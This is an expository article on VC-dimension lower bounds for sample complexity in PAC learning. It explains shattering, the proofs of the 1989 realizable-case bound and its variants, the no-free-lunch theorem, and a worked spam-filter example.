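# VC-dimension lower bounds on sample complexity: how a shattered set of points forces a minimum number of training examples

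## What do shattering, VC-dimension and sample complexity mean?

Statistical learning theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, studies how many examples a program needs before it can predict well. The theory measures the program against a fixed set of candidate rules, and the number it needs depends on how flexible that set is. Some sets of rules can fit every pattern of yes/no labels on a certain collection of points. The size of the largest such collection is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC-dimension, which the Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. If the dimension is d, no method can learn reliably from fewer examples than a number proportional to d, however fast its computer. Theorems of this form are called VC-dimension lower bounds.

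The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed the learning model behind them later, in 1984. It is usually called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". Valiant also required the program to finish in a reasonable time. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) separates that computational requirement from the statistical one, which is how much data the task requires if computing time is unlimited.

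### Learning from labelled examples

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x describes an object and y is a label, 0 or 1. For instance, x could be the word counts of an email, with y = 1 if it is spam. The examples are independent draws from a probability distribution D over such pairs. A learner is any procedure that takes m labelled examples (the training sample), but not D, as input and outputs a rule h, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible x. The error probability of h, written L(h), is the chance that h(x) differs from y on a fresh pair from D.

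On some distributions every rule makes many errors, so a fixed target such as "at most 5% errors" cannot always be met. The theory instead compares the learner with a hypothesis class H, a set of yes/no rules fixed before any data arrive. The best risk L* is the lowest error probability under D among the rules in H, or strictly the infimum, since an infinite class can approach a value without reaching it. The excess risk of the learner's rule h is L(h) − L*.

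The most familiar learner is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, which picks a rule in H that makes the fewest mistakes on the training sample. ERM is a proper learner, meaning its output always belongs to H. An improper learner may output any rule, but its error is still compared with that of the best rule in H.

Two numbers express how well a learner must do. The accuracy ε is the largest excess risk that counts as success. The confidence δ is the largest tolerable probability of failure. A learner meets ε and δ with m examples if, for every distribution D under consideration,

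P( L(h) ≤ L* + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the training sample and over any coin tosses that the learner makes. Neither number can be zero in general. A sample can, by bad luck, consist of the same point m times over, and δ covers such accidents. Even a typical sample is finite and leaves out some of the detail of D, which is what ε is for.

The number m may depend on ε, δ and H, but not on D. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, explain that D is unknown, so a sample size that varied with D would not help someone decide how much data to collect. They also describe certain nearest-neighbour methods whose sample size does depend on D. These methods approach the best possible error under every distribution without using a hypothesis class, but they can do so arbitrarily slowly, depending on D.

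The sample complexity m(ε, δ) of H is the smallest number of examples with which some learner meets ε and δ for every allowed distribution. Because it is a minimum over learners, it is a property of the learning problem, not of any one algorithm. It never decreases when ε or δ shrinks.

Some theorems bound the average excess risk over training samples instead of using ε and δ. Anthony and Bartlett show how to convert between the two kinds of guarantee. If a learner's average excess risk is at most εδ, then by Markov's inequality its excess risk exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Conversely, a learner that meets the guarantee with ε = δ = a/2 has average excess risk at most a. Its excess risk is at most a/2 except on a set of samples with total probability at most a/2, where it is at most 1, so each part adds at most a/2 to the average.

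### Clean labels and noisy labels

In the realizable setting, which Anthony and Bartlett call the restricted model, some rule in H labels every example correctly, so L* = 0 and excess risk equals error probability. For example, let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let H contain the threshold rules, which output 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Suppose the true threshold is 0.30 and the learner outputs the rule with threshold 0.32. The two rules disagree only for x between 0.30 and 0.32, so the learner's error probability is 0.02, which is small enough for ε = 0.05 but not for ε = 0.01.

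The agnostic setting drops the assumption. If the threshold stays at 0.30 but each label flips with probability 0.10, even the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, so L* = 0.10. A learner that outputs 0.32 errs with probability 0.10 on 98% of the line and 0.90 on the remaining 2%, so its total error is 0.098 + 0.018 = 0.116 and its excess risk is 0.016. The label bias α gives a quicker calculation. It is defined so that the likelier label at a point appears with probability (1 + α)/2. Here that probability is 0.90, so α = 0.8. The excess risk is α times the probability of the region where the learner chose the less likely label, which is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016.

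Labels can also be noise-free and still fit no rule in H. If the true label is 1 exactly when x lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the best threshold is 0.2, which mislabels everything above 0.9, so L* is again 0.10.

The agnostic setting allows every realizable distribution, so a learner that succeeds in the agnostic setting also succeeds in the realizable one. Any lower bound on sample complexity in the realizable setting therefore also holds in the agnostic setting, but an agnostic lower bound may not hold in the realizable setting.

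### Shattering

A set of k points can be labeled with 0s and 1s in 2^k ways. H shatters the set if the rules in H can produce all 2^k labelings. The VC-dimension d of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters, and it is infinite if H shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Threshold rules have VC-dimension 1. They shatter the single point 0, since the threshold −1 gives it the label 1 and the threshold 1 gives it the label 0. They shatter no pair of points s < t, because any rule that outputs 1 at s also outputs 1 everywhere to the right of s, so it cannot label t with 0.

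Intervals, which output 1 inside (a, b) and 0 outside, have VC-dimension 2. They shatter the points 1 and 2, because (0.5, 2.5) contains both points, (0.5, 1.5) only the first, (1.5, 2.5) only the second, and (3, 4) neither. They can't shatter any three points s < t < u, because an interval that contains s and u also contains t, which rules out the pattern 1, 0, 1.

The VC-dimension of rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes is 4. These rectangles can shatter four points arranged in a diamond, one each at the top, bottom, left and right. They cannot shatter any set of five points, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the set also contains every other point in it. No rectangle can therefore label those extreme points 1 and a leftover point 0.

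In these three cases the dimension equals the number of parameters that describe a rule, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a counterexample with a single parameter θ, where the rule outputs 1 when sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise. These rules can produce every labelling of the points 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. For a given labelling, θ is π times the sum of 1 and 10^i for every i where the i-th point should get the label 0. For the pattern 1, 0 on the first two points, θ = 101π. At x = 1/10 the angle is 10.1π, where the sine is positive. At x = 1/100 it is 1.01π, where the sine is negative. The same construction works for any number of points, so the VC-dimension is infinite.

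A finite class of N rules can shatter at most log₂ N points, since shattering k points takes 2^k different rules. But its VC-dimension can be far smaller than log₂ N. For example, the threshold rules on the whole numbers from 1 to a million include a million distinct rules but cannot shatter any set of two points.

### Half-spaces, and why one shattered set is enough

The most important class here is half-spaces. A half-space rule on n features has weights w₁, …, wₙ, one for each feature, and an offset b. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0. In the plane (n = 2), the boundary is a straight line. In neural network research, this rule is called the simple perceptron.

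Sutherland (2025) proves in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that half-spaces on n features shatter a set of n + 1 points. The points are the origin and e₁, …, eₙ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. For any pattern of labels on these points, let y₀, y₁, …, yₙ be the labels with each 0 replaced by −1, and let b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ. At the origin, the sum w·x + b is y₀/2, which has the sign of y₀. At eᵢ the sum is yᵢ + y₀/2, which has the sign of yᵢ because y₀/2 is half as large as yᵢ in absolute value. Half-spaces can therefore produce every pattern of labels on these points. In the plane, the pattern 1, 0, 1 on the origin, e₁ and e₂ gives b = ½ and weights −1 and 1, and the three sums are ½, −½ and 1½.

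Anthony and Bartlett prove that half-spaces shatter a set exactly when its points are affinely independent. In the plane, this means that the points are distinct and, if there are three, not on one line. At most n + 1 points can be affinely independent in n dimensions, so half-spaces there have VC-dimension d = n + 1.

To show that the VC-dimension is at least d, it is enough to find one set of d points that can be shattered, even if other sets of the same size cannot. Showing that it is at most d requires a proof that no set of d + 1 points can be shattered. For example, straight lines cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from both ends. They can shatter the three corners of a triangle, however, so their VC-dimension is at least 3.

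Lower bounds on sample complexity use only the easier half, the existence of a shattered set. Their proofs place all the probability on one such set, where the training sample doesn't determine the labels of the points it misses, and ignore the rest of H. If a set of size k is shattered, replacing d with k gives a valid bound, even if we don't know whether a larger shattered set exists. The bound also stays valid when more rules are added to H, because the larger class shatters the same set.

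### What a lower bound claims

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that ERM learns threshold rules in the realizable setting from ln(2/δ)/ε examples, rounded up, which is 530 when ε = δ = 0.01. This guarantee covers only one algorithm, so it shows that m(0.01, 0.01) is at most 530 but doesn't rule out a better method that needs only 300.

To prove that the sample complexity m(ε, δ) is larger than some number m, one must show that for every learner there is a distribution under which that learner, given m examples, has excess risk above ε with probability greater than δ. The distribution has to be chosen after the learner, because for any realizable distribution fixed in advance, some learner ignores its data and always outputs the correct rule for that distribution. That learner has zero error without seeing any examples, but it can do badly on other distributions.

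Sutherland (2025) notes in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that the bad distribution may depend on the learner and on the sample size m. Even when the VC-dimension is infinite and no finite sample size suffices, there may be no single distribution on which a given learner fails at every sample size. With more data, the learner may succeed on the old distribution but fail on a different one. These lower bounds describe the worst case, and a particular data set may be much easier.

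A lower bound that holds for every learner is stronger when "learner" is defined more broadly, whereas an upper bound needs only one successful learner. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989), which proved the standard bound for clean labels, allows the learner a string of random bits and unlimited computing power, and lets it output any rule, whether or not the rule is in H. Anthony and Bartlett's formal definition is narrower, with a deterministic learner whose output lies in H.

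### A running example

Suppose a spam filter describes each email by 1,000 word counts, and its error is compared with that of the best half-space on those features. The VC-dimension d is then 1,001. The shattered set from the proof consists of one email that contains none of the 1,000 words and 1,000 emails that each contain a different one of them, once. Half-spaces can label these 1,001 emails in all 2^1001 ways, roughly 2 × 10^301.

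Let ε = δ = 0.01. For at least 99 out of 100 training samples, the filter's error rate must be within one percentage point of the best half-space's. With clean labels, the filter may make at most one mistake per hundred emails. If the best half-space is itself wrong on 10% of emails, the filter may be wrong on up to 11%.

The number of examples needed grows as d/ε with noise-free labels and as d/ε² with noisy ones. Here d/ε is 100,100 and d/ε² is 10,010,000, a hundred times as many. The proven lower bounds are these quantities multiplied by constants well below one, so the two figures indicate only the scale of the problem, and nobody has proved that this many examples are necessary.

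## Why does a set of d shattered points call for about d examples?

Suppose H shatters a set of d points and a learner has the labels of half of them. H contains a rule for every way of labeling the other half, so the known labels give no information about the rest. The learner can only guess, and on average it is wrong half the time. In 1989 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used this observation in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* to prove a lower bound on the number of examples that grows in proportion to d.

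### The proof

Suppose each of the d shattered points has probability 1/d, and a separate fair coin toss fixes each point's label before any examples are drawn. All 2^d labellings are then equally likely. Because H shatters the set, some rule in H produces whichever labelling comes up, so this is the realizable setting. The learner then trains on m points drawn at random from this distribution, with their labels.

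Consider a point that the sample missed. Its coin had no effect on the sample, so the learner outputs the same rule whether that coin landed heads or tails. The rule is wrong at the point in exactly one of the two cases, so it errs there with probability 1/2. The sample contains at most m different points, so it misses at least d − m of them, and each carries probability 1/d. Averaged over the coins and the sample, therefore,

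average error ≥ (d − m) / (2d).

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses bowls of oatmeal as an example. Three yes/no features describe each bowl (hot or cold, bright or dull, smelly or not), so there are eight kinds. Let H contain all 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not, so d = 8. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four labellings of the last two remain possible. Whatever it predicts for those two, it makes no mistakes under one labelling, one mistake under two, and two mistakes under the fourth. Averaged over the four labellings, it makes one mistake on the eight kinds, an error rate of 1/8, which matches the formula for m = 6.

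A learner that meets ε and δ can't have a large average error. Its error is at most ε on good samples and 1 on bad ones, so the average is at most ε(1 − δ) + δ for every labelling, and so also for a random one. Putting the two inequalities together gives (d − m)/(2d) ≤ ε(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to

m ≥ (2(1 − ε)(1 − δ) − 1) d.

For the spam filter, d = 1,001 and ε = δ = 0.01. The factor in front of d is 0.9602, and 0.9602 × 1,001 ≈ 961.2, so every learner needs at least 962 examples.

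### Counting repeated draws

The proof underestimates the learner's average error because it treats all m draws as if they hit different points, when random draws often repeat. After 962 draws from the 1,001 emails in the shattered set, an average of about 383 emails have not appeared. The average error is then at least 19%, well above the limit of ε(1 − δ) + δ = 1.99%.

An exact count is no harder. One draw misses a given point with probability 1 − 1/d, so m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/d)^m. The learner errs on half of what it has missed, so

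average error ≥ (1 − 1/d)^m / 2.

For the spam filter, this bound falls to 1.99% only at m = 3,226, when about 40 emails are still missing from the sample and the learner gets about 20 of them wrong. The inequality is tight for this distribution, because a learner that memorizes every label in its sample and guesses the rest by coin toss has exactly this average error, whatever the true labelling.

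The new bound is more than three times the old one, but it still grows too slowly as ε shrinks. Reducing both ε and δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it from 3,226 to 5,525, while d/ε grows tenfold. The growth is only logarithmic, and it is also capped. With 11,520 draws, the sample contains all 1,001 emails with probability at least 99%, and a learner that memorizes them makes no mistakes. So for δ = 0.01, this distribution can never force more than 11,520 examples, however small ε is. To get a bound proportional to d/ε, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues had to put most of the probability on one point, so that the others are drawn less often.

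### Why the labels must come first

A shorter argument gives a stronger result but is wrong. Schapire and Qi (2018) present it as a warning in *Theoretical Machine Learning*. In this argument, the learner gets at most d/2 examples from the shattered set and produces its output. We then pick a rule in H that agrees with the sample and contradicts the output on every unseen point. Such a rule exists because H shatters the set. The learner is wrong on at least half the points, so its error is at least 1/2.

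The mistake is in the timing, because in the learning model the true labelling is fixed before anyone draws the sample and can't change in response to the learner. The conclusion is false as well as unproven. With 500 examples in the spam problem, a learner that memorizes its sample and guesses the other labels by coin toss has an average error of 30% under every labelling. An adversary could raise that to 50% only by choosing labels after seeing the coin tosses.

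Schapire and Qi repair the argument by comparing two experiments. In the first, someone tosses coins for all d labels, draws the sample, runs the learner and tests its rule on a fresh point. In the second, the experimenter draws the sample, tosses coins only for the points in it, runs the learner, draws the test point, and tosses a coin for that point if it is new. The two experiments have the same probabilities, because the coins are independent of the draws and of each other. The first fits the learning model, because the labels are fixed before the sample is drawn. In the second, no learner can predict the label of a new point better than chance, because the coin for that point is tossed after the learner has output its rule. The false proof was right to think of the labels as chosen late, but it chose them to make the learner wrong, whereas the coin tosses don't depend on the learner's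 output.

The repaired argument bounds an average over labellings, but the theorem requires one particular labelling. Some number in any list is at least as large as the list's average, so some labelling gives the learner an average error of at least (1 − 1/d)^m / 2. Mathematicians call this way of proving that an object exists without identifying it the probabilistic method, and Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, notes that people often credit it to Paul Erdős.

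Any learner with 962 examples in the spam problem breaks its guarantee on at least 17% of the 2^1001 labellings. Its average error over all the labellings is at least 19%, and its error on any one of them is at most 100%. For the average to be that high, at least 17% of the labellings must have an average error above 1.99%, which is more than the guarantee allows.

### For every learner, a bad distribution

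The proof chooses the labelling after the learner and the sample size m are fixed, as a lower bound requires. A labelling that defeats one learner can suit another. For example, a filter that marks every unfamiliar email as spam does badly if all 1,001 emails are legitimate but makes no mistakes if they are all spam. The reverse is true of a filter that lets every unfamiliar email through.

The distribution over the emails is the same for every learner, and only the labels depend on the learner. Random labels are equally hard for every learner, but a random labelling is a mixture of the 2^d possible labellings, not a single distribution that a learner could face in the realizable setting. Tossing a fresh coin for every example would give a single distribution, but a useless one, because the same email could appear with different labels, so every rule would err half the time and no learner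 would have any excess risk.

It is easy to state the theorem with its quantifiers in the wrong order. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Theorem and the Double Sampling Trick* (2011), Ngo puts the distribution and the target rule before "any learning algorithm". Read literally, that statement is false, because once the target rule is fixed, some learning algorithm always outputs it. Ngo's proof is still sound, because it starts with a given learner, averages over targets, and picks the target at the end.

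### Randomness, computing power and rules outside H

The proof assumes almost nothing about the learner except that it turns a labelled sample into a rule, so most of the obvious ways around the bound fail.

The bound also holds for a learner that tosses coins. Once the outcomes of the tosses are fixed, the learner is deterministic, so the bound on its average error over random labellings applies. The bound still holds after averaging over the outcomes, and we choose a bad labelling only after that. Coin tosses can't take the learner's worst-case error below the bound, but they can protect it against a labelling that makes its fixed guesses wrong. With 500 examples, a learner that memorizes its sample and answers 0 everywhere else has an average error of 61% if all the true labels are 1. If it tosses a fair coin instead of answering 0, its average error is 30% for every labelling.

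Computing power doesn't help either, because the proof puts no limit on the learner's running time. A learner could search through every half-space, or every rule of any kind, and still not know the labels of the points it hasn't seen.

An improper learner, which may output rules outside H, gains no advantage here. Any rule labels the d shattered points with some pattern of zeros and ones, and H already contains a rule that produces that pattern. Blumer and colleagues therefore state their bound for any hypothesis space, meaning any set of rules from which the learner picks its output.

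The argument also weakens if the learner can choose which points to ask about. If it asks about emails in the shattered set, it can avoid repeats, so the figure of 3,226 no longer holds. Each answer still reveals only one label, though, so the figure of 962 does. Questions about other points are harder to analyze, because one answer may give information about several labels. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) studies Valiant's original 1984 model, which differs from the later PAC model. The learner gets only examples labelled 1, may ask for the label of any point, and must never output 1 where the truth is 0. The paper proves that with ε = δ = 1/3 the learner needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples and questions, or 112 for the spam filter. The constant is much smaller, but the growth is still linear in d.

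### Classes with infinite VC-dimension

The same counting argument shows that if H has infinite VC-dimension, no number of examples guarantees an average error much below 1/2. Suppose H shatters a set of k × m points and the learner gets m examples from it. The sample covers at most 1/k of the set, so for some labelling the average error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With infinite VC-dimension, H shatters such a set for every k and m. For example, the one-parameter sine rules from the previous section shatter a set of 100 million points. If a learner gets a million examples from that set, its average error is at least 49.5% for some value of θ, which is barely better than guessing.

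A class with infinite VC-dimension shatters arbitrarily large sets, so no finite number of examples m can meet ε and δ when both are small. Such a class, for example the set of all rules on an infinite domain, is therefore not PAC learnable.

Blumer and colleagues point out that some unlearnable classes are still usable in practice. Unions of s intervals on a line have VC-dimension 2s, so the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC-dimension. The class of convex polygons in the plane does too, because for any number of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are a chosen subset of them leaves out the others. Good algorithms exist for both classes if the number of examples may grow with the number of intervals or edges in the true rule. Infinite VC-dimension rules out a single sample size that works for the whole class and is fixed before anyone knows how complicated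 the true rule is.

In the other direction, Blumer and colleagues proved that finite VC-dimension is enough for learning. Any learner that always outputs a rule in H consistent with its sample will succeed, provided that H satisfies a technical condition about which sets have a well-defined probability. The condition is necessary, since *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) gives a class on the interval from 0 to 1 with VC-dimension 1 and a consistent learner that fails on it. The lower bound doesn't need the condition because the distribution it uses is concentrated on finitely many points.

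### No free lunch

Computer scientists often meet this argument as the "no free lunch" theorem. *Understanding Machine Learning* states the theorem for the case where H contains every rule on the domain and m is less than half the number of points. For every learner, there is a labelling on which its error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although another learner would make no errors. Both bounds follow from the average error of at least 1/4. If the error reaches 1/8 with probability p, its average is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which is at least 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote out the proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step.

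A broader claim is also called the no-free-lunch theorem. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, averaged equally over all possible labellings, every learner has an error of exactly 1/2 on the points outside its sample. He concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. On this view, choosing the method that does best on held-out data is no more justified than choosing the one that does worst.

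Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion. Wolpert's average gives every labelling equal weight, and under that weighting the labels already seen carry no information about the others, so adopting it as a description of the world means assuming that learning is impossible. This objection is convincing against Wolpert's reading, but it doesn't affect the lower bound. The proof of the bound uses coin tosses only to show that a bad labelling exists, and doesn't assume that real emails get their labels that way.

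The uniform distribution over points is just as artificial. The original theorem no longer applies once there is a limit on how evenly the probability is spread, so *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) gives a version for inputs with uneven probabilities.

No learner succeeds on every task without some assumption about the task. The choice of H is such an assumption, and the guarantees for ERM hold relative to that choice, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) also stresses. The VC-dimension doesn't show whether the assumption is a good one. Sutherland illustrates this with the half-space rules for spam. If we reverse the output of every rule on emails with an odd number of words, the new class shatters exactly the same sets as the old one. Its VC-dimension is still 1,001 and the same lower bounds apply, but it would make a terrible spam filter.

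## Why does the number grow as 1/ε when labels are free of noise?

With equally likely points, the lower bound barely rises as ε shrinks. For accuracy to be expensive, the informative examples have to become rarer, which is why Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gave most of the probability to a single point. They proved in 1989 that if H has VC-dimension d ≥ 2, every learner that meets ε and δ in the realizable setting needs

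m ≥ (d − 1)/(32ε)

examples, for any ε up to 1/8 and any δ up to 1/100. The best earlier bound, from Blumer and colleagues, grew as d + (1/ε) ln(1/δ), with d and 1/ε in separate terms. The new bound multiplies them. Blumer and colleagues published their paper in the same year and reported the improvement in a footnote.

### One heavy point and many light ones

Take a shattered set of d points and give one of them, the heavy point, probability 1 − 8ε. The other r = d − 1 points, the light points, share the remaining 8ε equally. The heavy point always has the same label, which the learner may know in advance. A fair coin flip sets each light point's label, as in the proof for equally likely points.

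For the spam filter with ε = 0.01, let the heavy point be the email that contains none of the 1,000 words. It makes up 92% of the mail, and each of the 1,000 one-word emails turns up about once in 12,500 emails. In a batch of 100 examples, about 92 are blank and only about eight can teach the learner anything.

The total probability of the light points should be cε for some constant c > 2. If it were 2ε or less, a learner could guess all their labels by coin toss and have an average error of at most ε, so it would need no examples of them. If it did not shrink with ε, the learner would see light points too often for the bound to grow as 1/ε. The learner must see some fixed fraction of the r light points, and each draw is a light point with probability proportional to ε, so it needs a number of draws proportional to r/ε.

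### The proof

A sample is poor if it contains at most r/2 different light points. After a poor sample, the learner has no information about the labels of at least r/2 light points and gets half of these wrong on average. Each light point has probability 8ε/r, so these r/4 or more mistakes give an average error of at least 2ε. In the spam example, the learner has not seen at least 500 of the one-word emails and mislabels at least 250 of them on average, which is at least 2% of the mail.

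This average is over labellings, with the sample held fixed. Whether a sample is poor depends only on which points it contains, not on their labels, so the same bound holds if we also average over poor samples. Some labelling must then have an average error of at least 2ε over the poor samples, and the rest of the proof uses that labelling.

An average error of 2ε doesn't yet show that the learner fails often, because a few disastrous samples could account for all of it. In this distribution they can't. We can assume that the learner labels the heavy point correctly, since correcting its output there would only reduce its error. Its error is then at most 8ε, the total probability of the light points. Let p be the probability that the error exceeds ε on a poor sample. The error is at most 8ε when that happens and at most ε when it doesn't, so

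2ε ≤ 8εp + ε(1 − p),

which gives p ≥ 1/7. If the only limit on the error were 1, the same calculation would give p ≥ ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% for the spam filter, and the theorem would hold only for δ smaller than roughly ε.

It remains to show that poor samples are common enough. With m = r/(32ε) examples, the average number of draws that land on light points is 8εm = r/4. A sample that isn't poor needs more than r/2 such draws, over twice the average. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues limit the probability of this with a Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how rarely a count of independent events is far from its average. A count with average μ reaches 2μ with probability at most e^(−μ/3), which here is e^(−r/12).

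The limit of 1/100 on δ comes from the smallest case, r = 1. There e^(−1/12) is about 0.920, so a sample is poor with probability at least 0.0799, and the learner fails with probability at least a seventh of that, or 0.0114. For larger classes, the lower bound on the failure probability is much higher. For the spam filter, 3,125 examples include about 250 one-word emails on average, and the chance of more than 500 is below 10^−36. Practically every sample is poor, so for some labelling the learner fails with probability at least about 1/7, and 3,125 examples are too few even for δ = 0.14.

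### From an average to a probability

The step from average error to probability of failure is easy to get wrong. Michael Kearns, who helped prove the 1989 theorem, and Umesh Vazirani sketch the same proof in the textbook chapter *The Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. They calculate the learner's average error and conclude from Markov's inequality that the error is at least half this average with probability at least 1/2. In the lecture notes *VC Dimension Lower Bound* (2011), Jennifer Wortman Vaughan warns students of a bug in this use of the inequality.

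Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantity is often large. For example, the quantity can exceed twice its average at most half the time. If a learner's error is 100% on one sample in ten and zero on the others, its average error is 10%, but its error reaches 5% only one time in ten. To show from the average that the error is often large, a proof also needs an upper limit on the error, such as the 8ε above. Vaughan uses a limit of 1 in a proof for equally likely points, much as in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem.

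Kearns and Vazirani's conclusion is still true, but for a different reason. Given the sample, the labels of the unseen points are still independent fair coin tosses, so the number of mistakes the learner makes on u unseen points has the same distribution as the number of heads in u tosses. That distribution is symmetric around u/2, so with probability at least 1/2 the learner makes at least u/2 mistakes, which is the full average rather than half of it.

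This matters in Jacob Abernethy's lecture notes *PAC Learning Lower Bounds* (2015), where the light points share a total probability of only 4ε and the bound is (d − 1)/(16ε), or 6,250 for the spam filter. A learner that has missed half the light points then has an average error of exactly ε, so the calculation that gave 1/7 gives zero. Abernethy states without proof that the learner must see half the light points. That isn't strictly true, since a learner can be lucky with its guesses. But by the symmetry argument, if more than half the light points are unseen, the error exceeds ε with probability at least 1/2, which is what the proof needs.

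Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, used the symmetry of the coin tosses to lower the constant from 32 to 12, for δ below 1/20 and ε below 1/2. They gave each light point probability 1/m, so a sample of m examples misses more than a third of them on average. When m is at most r/(12ε), the learner's error exceeds ε if it mislabels more than r/12 light points. If more than r/6 are unseen, it mislabels that many at least half the time. An inequality that uses only the mean and variance of the number of unseen points shows that more than r/6 are unseen with probability at least 1/10, so the learner fails with probability at least 1/20. For the spam filter, the bound rises from 3,125 to 8,333 examples.

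### Counting bits

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) uses information theory to prove the same growth rate without looking at the learner's mistakes one by one. The paper is mainly about learners that receive quantum states instead of ordinary examples. In the proof, the light points again share a total probability of 4ε, and their r labels are r random bits. An output with error at most ε can get at most r/4 of these bits wrong.

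Before training, all 2^r patterns of labels are possible. At most 2^(0.811r) of them differ from any given output in r/4 places or fewer, so a successful learner must gain at least about 0.189r bits of information about the true labels from the examples. Each example supplies at most one bit, and none if it is a copy of the heavy point, so the average is at most 4ε bits per example. Dividing 0.189r by 4ε gives a lower bound on the number of examples that is proportional to r/ε.

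In the spam example, the learner has to gain about 187 bits, after a small allowance for the 1% of samples on which it may fail. In this distribution, 96% of the emails are blank, and the learner already knows their label. The label of any other email supplies at most one bit, so each email supplies at most 0.04 bits on average, and the learner needs at least 4,669 emails.

### How the bounds compare for the spam filter

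At ε = δ = 0.01, the 1989 theorem gives 3,125 examples, slightly fewer than the 3,226 from the proof with equally likely points. The heavy point gives a better bound when ε is smaller. At ε = δ = 0.001, the 1989 theorem gives 31,250 examples and the older proof gives 5,525.

The comparison at 0.01 also understates the effect of the heavy point, because 3,226 came from an exact count of repeated draws, whereas the constant 32 includes several loose roundings. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues write that they made no serious attempt to optimize it. With 3,125 examples, the learner's average error on their distribution is still 3.1%, about three times the target.

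The exact count works here too. With a light point's probability, 8ε/r, in place of 1/d, it gives

average error ≥ 4ε (1 − 8ε/r)^m.

The error on bad samples is now at most 8ε instead of 1, so a learner that meets the ε and δ requirements has average error at most ε(1 − δ) + 8εδ. For the spam filter this is 1.07%, and the lower bound on average error falls to that level only at m = 16,483. The construction is the same as in the 1989 proof, and the calculation needs no Chernoff bound.

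| Lower bound for the spam filter (d = 1,001) | ε = δ = 0.01 | ε = δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely points, exact count | 3,226 | 5,525 |
| 1989 theorem, (d − 1)/(32ε) | 3,125 | 31,250 |
| Information count | 4,669 | 47,131 |
| Devroye and Lugosi, (d − 1)/(12ε) | 8,333 | 83,333 |
| Heavy point, exact count | 16,483 | 172,415 |

The values in every row except the first grow about tenfold when ε shrinks tenfold. If we require only a small average error and drop δ, the bound is a little higher still. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that a slight change to their proof shows that with fewer than (d − 1)/(2eε) examples, where e ≈ 2.718, the learner's average error is at least ε for some target and distribution. For the spam filter, that is about 18,394 examples.

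### The price of confidence

None of the formulas in the table grows without limit as δ approaches zero. A separate argument, which needs only two points, shows that the number of examples must also grow with ln(1/δ).

Choose two rules in H that agree at a point a and disagree at a point b. Any class with at least three rules contains such a pair, because two rules that agree nowhere are opposites, and a third rule can't be the opposite of both. Give b probability ε and a the rest. With probability (1 − ε)^m, all m examples are copies of a. Their labels then fit both rules, so whatever label the learner predicts for b is wrong under one of them, and its error under that rule is at least ε. Moving a little probability from a to b makes the error exceed ε.

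Anthony and Bartlett simplify the result to m > (1/(2ε)) ln(1/δ), which requires at least 231 examples when ε = δ = 0.01. Blumer and colleagues give the sharper bound ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ), which requires at least 456. Solving (0.99)^m ≤ 0.01 directly gives 459. These figures are for deterministic learners. A learner that guesses the label of b at random is wrong half the time under either rule, so the condition becomes (0.99)^m ≤ 0.02 and the minimum falls to 390.

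The two-point argument also applies to the threshold rules, which the 1989 theorem doesn't cover because their VC-dimension is 1. When ε = δ = 0.01, ERM learns these rules from 530 examples. No method can learn them from 300, and the minimum is between 390 and 530.

Together, the two bounds show that the sample complexity is at least a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, since the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The d term arises because a sample that is too small will normally miss many of the light points. The ln(1/δ) term arises because the sample may miss b altogether, which is rare and matters only if δ is smaller than the probability of that happening. For the spam filter, the two-point bound exceeds 3,125 only if δ is below about 10^−14.

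Researchers still build on the combined bound. *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences* (2026) considers learners that must also perform well on distributions somewhat different from the one that produced their data. Its lower-bound proof shows that such a learner also meets the ordinary guarantee at a suitable accuracy, so the classical bound applies to it.

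### Learners that the theorem showed to be optimal

Before 1989, researchers had efficient algorithms for learning several classes of logical rules but did not know whether other methods could learn from far fewer examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues used their theorem to show that several of these algorithms needed the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor.

The simplest class is the monomials, which are ANDs of conditions on n yes/no features, such as "contains 'prize' and does not contain 'meeting'". The n inputs that have a single 0 and 1s everywhere else form a shattered set. To label only a given subset of them 1, the monomial requires a 1 in each position where an input outside the subset has its 0. The VC-dimension is therefore at least n, and the sample complexity grows at least as n/ε.

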